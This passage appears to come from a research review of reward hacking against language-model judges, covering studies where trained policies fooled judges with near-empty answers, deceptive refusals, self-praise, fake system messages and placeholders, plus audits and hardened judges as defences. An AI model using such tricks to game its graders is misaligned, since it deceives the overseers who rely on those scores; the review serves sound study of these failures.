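| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold evaluator's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on the gold evaluator's verdicts |
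| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Judge that won under the gold evaluator | Reasoning | Answer-only |

In both studies, the judges that did best worked in the same way as the gold evaluator, and reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning did poorly. One possible explanation is that a judge protects a policy's gold score if it makes the same mistakes as the gold evaluator, whether or not it reasons. This explanation is inferred from the two papers together, and neither team tested it.

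Such a match could matter because policies eventually write answers unlike any in the judges' training data. A judge can agree with the gold evaluator on ordinary answers for many reasons, but it's more likely to agree on unfamiliar ones if it reaches its verdicts in a similar way. A judge that has learned to follow gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may accept the same false excuse for a refusal. A small answer-only Qwen3 judge may overrate the same opening line as a large one. In either case, when the policy finds an answer that its judge scores too highly, the gold evaluator does the same, and the gold score rises.

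Raychev and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar stories, trained judges may increasingly share the preferences of the models they started from. Part of the advantage they found for answer-only judges could then come from resembling the gold evaluator rather than from choosing stories that people would prefer. They propose comparing the gold evaluator with the untrained model it came from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training.

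Liu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter judge also learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning, but the policies trained with it still declined. A judge that small may be unable to imitate the gold evaluator well enough. The deceptive answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges. This suggests that they exploit weaknesses common to many language models, as well as ones inherited from a particular gold evaluator.

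Distillation may also have helped by teaching the judges to reason better. When Raychev and colleagues distilled reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B into a 4-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for reinforcement learning. But that teacher had not learned the gold evaluator's preferences, and the researchers didn't report training a policy with the resulting judge.

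The length of training could also matter. In Liu and colleagues' study, gold scores rose fastest after step 700, and each step used at least 1,024 answers. Raychev and colleagues stopped after about 460 steps of 384 stories each, when several of their best policies were still at or near their peak. With longer training, their study might also have shown a late surge, or a collapse under the answer-only judges.

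To test this directly, researchers would train two gold evaluators from the same model on the same human labels, one that reasons before its verdict and one that doesn't. Each would label data for answer-only judges and reasoning judges of the same size. Some reasoning judges would learn from verdicts alone, and others would also learn to imitate reasoning from the gold evaluator or another model. Researchers would then train a policy with each judge and have the two gold evaluators and human readers rate every policy.

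If matching explains the results, each kind of judge should win under the gold evaluator that resembles it. If reasoning itself protects a judge, the reasoning judges should win under both evaluators and with the human readers.

The researchers could run a much easier check on answers they already have. Liu and colleagues could give the deceptive refusals to their answer-only judges, and Raychev and colleagues could have a reasoning evaluator reassess their stories. If the answer-only judges gave the refusals low scores, that would show they don't share that weakness. They might then be useful for monitoring a policy trained with a reasoning judge, even if they work poorly for training one.

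### Does accuracy predict a judge's value in training?

In both studies, a judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicted how well it trained a policy. In Liu and colleagues' study, the answer-only judge with rubrics agreed with the gold evaluator slightly more closely (89.7) than did the two judges distilled from the gold evaluator's high-effort reasoning (85.9 and 89.3). Yet policies trained with the answer-only judge hacked their rewards, while policies trained with the two reasoning judges kept improving their gold scores. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the more accurate kind of judge usually trained the worse policy.

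Raychev and colleagues also saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%. The later version had become better at judging stories written by people, but during policy training it had to judge stories written by a changing policy. This was a single comparison without repeated runs, so it doesn't show that developers should generally stop training their judges early.

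The possible explanation for the *Writing-Zero* results may also apply here: a judge's scattered errors partly cancel out, but errors that favour the same trick add up, and may become more common as the policy uses that trick more.

The strongest evidence in favour of accuracy comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each reward model, the researchers used DPO to train a copy of Llama to prefer the answers that reward model scored highest over others. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies, without knowing which was which.

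Reward models' accuracy at predicting human choices was the best predictor of the policies' ratings, with a reported correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category, which an average hides. Scores on RewardBench, the older benchmark, correlated negatively with the policies' ratings.

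With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Frick and colleagues compared many measures and reported the best. The correlation also had clear exceptions. Given pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model picked the right answer 63% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so 60% of the time. But the policy trained with the smaller model was rated 31 points higher, a difference well beyond the sampling error.

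This was also a weak test of reward hacking. Every answer came from the starting model, so the policies could not find and exploit a reward model's mistakes over many rounds. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that training methods in which the policy keeps writing new answers may place different demands on a reward model. Accuracy can therefore be a good guide in their experiment without contradicting Raychev and colleagues, who found it a poor one in theirs.

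In studies of other training methods, accuracy mattered less. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and equally accurate reward models could produce different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) predicted the results of best-of-n selection well, but when the reward models were used to train policies, the results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family. The paper also cites *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) for evidence that the spread of scores affects training. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score offers a policy little to learn from, at least if training doesn't rescale the scores.

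In an older experiment, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained small T5 models to answer questions and got better results with moderately accurate reward models than with the most accurate ones. But the evaluators that measured quality were right only about 70% to 78% of the time, barely more often than the best reward models, so some of this result may come from the evaluators' errors.

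### Designing a test that predicts better

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to find out what kind of fixed test would predict overoptimisation. They used mathematics problems, for which they could check the answers, and 14 reward models, including some that score each step of a solution. For every problem, a policy wrote 1,024 solutions and the reward model picked the best. The researchers plotted how the proxy reward and the true reward changed as the selection got stronger, then calculated

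γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-reward curve.

If the area between the curves is 1 and the area under the true-reward curve is 4, γ is 0.25. A value near zero means the proxy reward closely follows the true one. γ also explained more than 70% of the variation in the results of policies trained with PPO. But calculating it takes over 500,000 model calls per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that gives similar results with less compute.

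They compared 16 ways of building a test from correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows three of them and how much of the variation in γ each explained for one of the study's two policies.

| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 3% |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
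| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The mathematics part of RewardBench uses the design in the top row. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and skip many steps, while the incorrect solutions tend to be much wordier, so a reward model can tell them apart without checking the mathematics. GPT-4o's versions average 407 tokens and show each step, which makes style a weaker clue. In the bottom row, the reward model must score the correct solution above all nine incorrect ones to get any credit, so a weakness for one kind of error is more likely to lower its score.

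A test that predicted γ better didn't always predict PPO results better. One test explained close to 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using γ as a guide and not as the final goal. They tested only mathematics and reward models that output scores, so their results don't show which test would work for a judge that writes out its reasoning about an essay or a story.

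Developers could add answers from late in earlier training runs to such a test, since ordinary test sets lack them. But this covers only tricks that a policy has already found. The *Echo-N1* judge did well on earlier hacked outputs, yet the policy trained with it still exploited it in a new way.

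## What new weaknesses do judges that read and write text have?

Like a scalar reward model, a judge can favor long or confident answers. But it is also a language model that follows instructions and completes unfinished text, and a policy can exploit both behaviors. An answer may include a message to the judge, such as an assurance that the answer is correct, which the judge may treat as evidence. An answer may also omit an essential part, which the judge may fill in during its own reasoning and then credit to the answer.

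A scalar model could also learn to give high scores to self-praise, so the first weakness isn't unique to judges that write. Only judges that write can have the second, because it involves filling a gap in an answer while writing about it. The refusals containing self-praise in Liu and colleagues' study exploited the first weakness. The rubric judges that gave credit for points an answer only implied may have shown a mild form of the second.

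Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often judges accept answers that contain no mathematics. Each judge compared such answers with the reference answers to 471 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, accepted a bare claim that the answer was provably correct on about 90% of problems, an appeal to authority on 61%, and text posing as a system message on 30%. A larger model from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted the fake system message on only 0.6% of problems but accepted a single meaningless symbol on 84.7%.

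### Near-empty answers

When a training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered that its LLM judge was accepting answers that contained no reasoning (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on reasoning questions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the reward by comparing each answer with a reference. Despite a KL penalty, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were the same short phrase that introduced reasoning without giving any. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's answers as correct.

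The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers on five sets of questions. The answers were punctuation marks, a blank space and short phrases that introduce a solution. A reliable judge would reject all of them.

| Judge | Accepted on average | Accepted in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
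| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted these answers about five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, largely ignoring the policy's answer. When they removed the question from the prompt, the larger model's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Removing the question is easy, but a judge can't assess an essay or advice without knowing what the user asked for.

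Asking the judges to reason first, and taking the majority of five verdicts, gave mixed results. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the larger Qwen model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller one. On school arithmetic, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Llama 3 8B's rate on the harder mathematics fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. The researchers introduced reasoning and voting together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Voting probably helped little, because all five verdicts came from the same judge, sampled with little randomness.

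These rates don't carry over directly to preference judging. The judges only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference, whereas a preference judge weighs an answer's quality, often against another answer, so a near-empty answer would have to beat a real one. However, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Raina and colleagues in which adding short stock phrases to poor answers made judges much more likely to prefer them. That result doesn't show how often a policy would discover such phrases while training against a preference judge.

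Judges that compare text with a reference can also fail in the ways older reward models do. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to predict the next line of everyday conversations. A judge scored how well each prediction matched what the person actually said. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the replies became wordy and over-accommodating. In blind comparisons with the real replies, people chose the starting model's reply 36.5% of the time and never chose one from a judge-trained policy. Letting the policy reason before replying raised the judge's scores further but made the policy even worse at predicting the real replies.

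### When the judge fills in the blank

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy to propose research ideas. Each prompt was a question taken from a published paper. A judge read the question, the paper's abstract and the policy's idea, and gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's method and 0 if it didn't.

The policy learned to write a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge could see the abstract, and it filled in the missing idea as part of its reasoning. It then compared this idea with the abstract, found a good match and gave the policy full reward.

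In this case, the reasoning that was supposed to protect the judge supplied the content that misled it. An answer-only judge might also have accepted the placeholder, but not because of its own written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for their large judges, which may solve the problem themselves and then credit the policy with the solution. In both cases the judge had a correct reference answer. A judge without one could still fill in the gaps in a vague argument and give the policy too much credit, though neither study tests this.

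Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with a committee of three, all built from gpt-oss-120b. Two analysts break the paper's method and the proposed idea into parts and debate whether they match, then an evaluator reads the debate and decides. The researchers tested both designs on 177 ideas labelled by seven experts. Some of the ideas came from hacked training runs. Of the ideas the single judge accepted, 85% were valid. Every idea the committee accepted was valid, but it accepted only 30% of the valid ideas, compared with 49% for the single judge.

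The perfect score comes from a small sample. The reported figures imply that about 55 of the 177 ideas were valid, so the committee accepted about 17 in each run. Even with no mistakes among those 17, the true error rate for accepted ideas could be as high as 16%, about the same as the single judge's measured rate. The researchers also tried more than 50 prompting strategies and refined them on the same 177 ideas, so the final design may work better on those ideas than on new ones.

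They did use the committee to train policies. On 30 open research questions, experts rated the trained policy's ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the starting model's. They rated the trained policy's ideas slightly lower for feasibility. The trained policy wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it rated most novel, which may account for some of the gain. How much the committee contributed is also unclear, because the comparison included no policy trained with the single judge.

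### Which weakness will a policy find?

A judge may accept many kinds of bad answer that a policy never happens to write. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine both rates in a measure called exposure, the number of rewards a pattern should earn per training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted by the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

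To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on mathematics problems, using seven judges. They studied 14 patterns of empty or deceptive answers, but the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 samples. So they added the patterns to a short fine-tuning stage before GRPO, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and varied which patterns appeared at each rate.

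The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. In six more runs, the researchers added just two patterns, chosen so that either the acceptance rate or the frequency would predict the wrong one. Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six.

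All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. GRPO helps explain why. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets a rescaled reward of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

The judges at first accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives 1.9, and about 64% on easy ones, which gives 0.7. A successful trick therefore changes the policy much more when honest attempts usually fail. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

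When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern exploited first, the policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In several other runs, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate later replaced the first one. A developer who fixes only the predicted exploit should therefore expect another.

These results cover one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that the researchers had added themselves. A larger policy might invent patterns that an audit of known ones would miss.

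In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether hacking of judges that see no reference answer depends on the judge's accuracy or on the gap in ability between judge and policy. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic, in 12 pairings with judges that had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a solution and answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning, and the probabilities it assigned to those two words determined the reward.

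The policies' real accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing, although the judges accepted more and more of their answers. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one made no clear gain even then, so its lack of progress can't be due only to the judges.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). When training the smaller policy, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 45% to 99% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and from 16% to 47% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama and OLMo judges of about the same size as the larger Qwen judge ended at 76% and 89%.

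The evidence on how quickly a policy fools its judge is less clear. The smaller policy fooled a 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled a 7-billion-parameter one, although the 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of its policy in ability. This is evidence against the idea that a wide gap protects the judge, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of the gap statistically from that of the judge's accuracy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well, so the study provides little evidence about a strong policy paired with a weak judge. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, which makes independent replication more important.

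The answers that fooled these judges were ordinary solutions with a mistake somewhere, such as one that set out every step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A filter for suspicious phrases wouldn't catch them, because they contained no odd symbols or messages.

Accuracy predicted the extent of hacking in Wang's study but was a poor guide in Lyu and colleagues'. One of their judges, a verifier with 97.9% balanced accuracy, was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it was built from (93.3%) was exploited in one. The difference may come from how often the policies produced answers that the judge could wrongly accept. Wang's policies began by getting 39% and 67% of problems wrong, so hacking depended mainly on how many of those wrong solutions the judge accepted. The patterns exploited in Lyu and colleagues' study were rare, so hacking also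 depended on how likely the policy was to produce them, and a test on ordinary answers couldn't show how the judge would respond to them.

### Defences and their costs

Auditing exposure before training takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from the policy on each set of problems, about 5% of what one training run produces, and the audits took about 12 of the study's 242 GPU hours. They later tested the predictions in training runs. An audit only identifies a risk, so the developer still has to change the judge or the policy.

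Developers can also retrain a judge on its failures. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained two judges on the combined set. The judge with 7 billion parameters accepted near-empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The judge with 32 billion parameters accepted them 0.8% of the time on average and 5.4% in the worst case. None of the ten near-empty answers used in the test appeared in the added examples. The smaller judge agreed with people about as well as one trained without the additions.

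Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in checking answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the original 160,000 examples accepted near-empty answers 1.1% of the time, down from 12.6% before training. But such training can also make a judge easier to fool. Lyu and colleagues' accurate verifier accepted one meaningless symbol on 63% of problems, while the model it was built from accepted it on 13%. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built to check answers, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in six runs.

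Zhao and colleagues do not report training a policy against their new judges. Wang cites *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), which reports such a test of another hardened judge. The hardening removed the sudden rises in false acceptances during GRPO on mathematics, but that work also concerned short strings. Retraining on truncated solutions gives a judge no practice at finding an arithmetic error in a complete solution.

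Evaluators from other model families require an extra call for each answer they check, and their errors can still overlap considerably. Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge had little effect on the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two stronger ones partly worked. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) examined judges that estimate the probability that a response is harmful. Jev, a commercial judge, confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Two open safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of those 30, but each would have missed only about 3 if the errors were independent. Neither study tested a mixed panel as the reward.

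A developer can also save compute by using a fast model for most answers and calling a strong judge only when the fast model is uncertain. Lee and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues (2025) did this during policy training, using a reward model as the fast model. Suppose the fast model uses 1 unit of compute per answer and the strong judge uses 20. Lee and colleagues' threshold would send 19.4% of their test responses to the strong judge, for an average of 1 + 0.194 × 20 = 4.9 units per answer, compared with 20 if the strong judge handled every answer.

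But the strong judge never receives cases where the cheap judge is confident but wrong. With Lee and colleagues' threshold, the cheap judge confidently misjudged 11.2% of harmful responses. A stricter threshold cut this to 1.9% but sent 63% of all responses to the strong judge, which would raise the cost in the example to 13.6 units. Likewise, a scalar model that confidently prefers padding would never send a padded answer to the strong judge.

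Lee and colleagues also tested whether training moves policies into this blind spot. When the reward was Jev's probability that the answer was harmless, the number of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, though usually more slowly than the number it caught. When they turned the probability into a yes-or-no reward, the number that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs. A yes-or-no reward gives full credit to any answer that Jev rates less than 50% likely to be harmful, so the policy gains nothing by making a borderline answer safer.

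Calling a stronger judge more often might not have helped much. Two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of training and found 10 harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. The backup judge, GPT-4o-mini, caught none of the 10, and no frontier model the researchers tried caught more than one.
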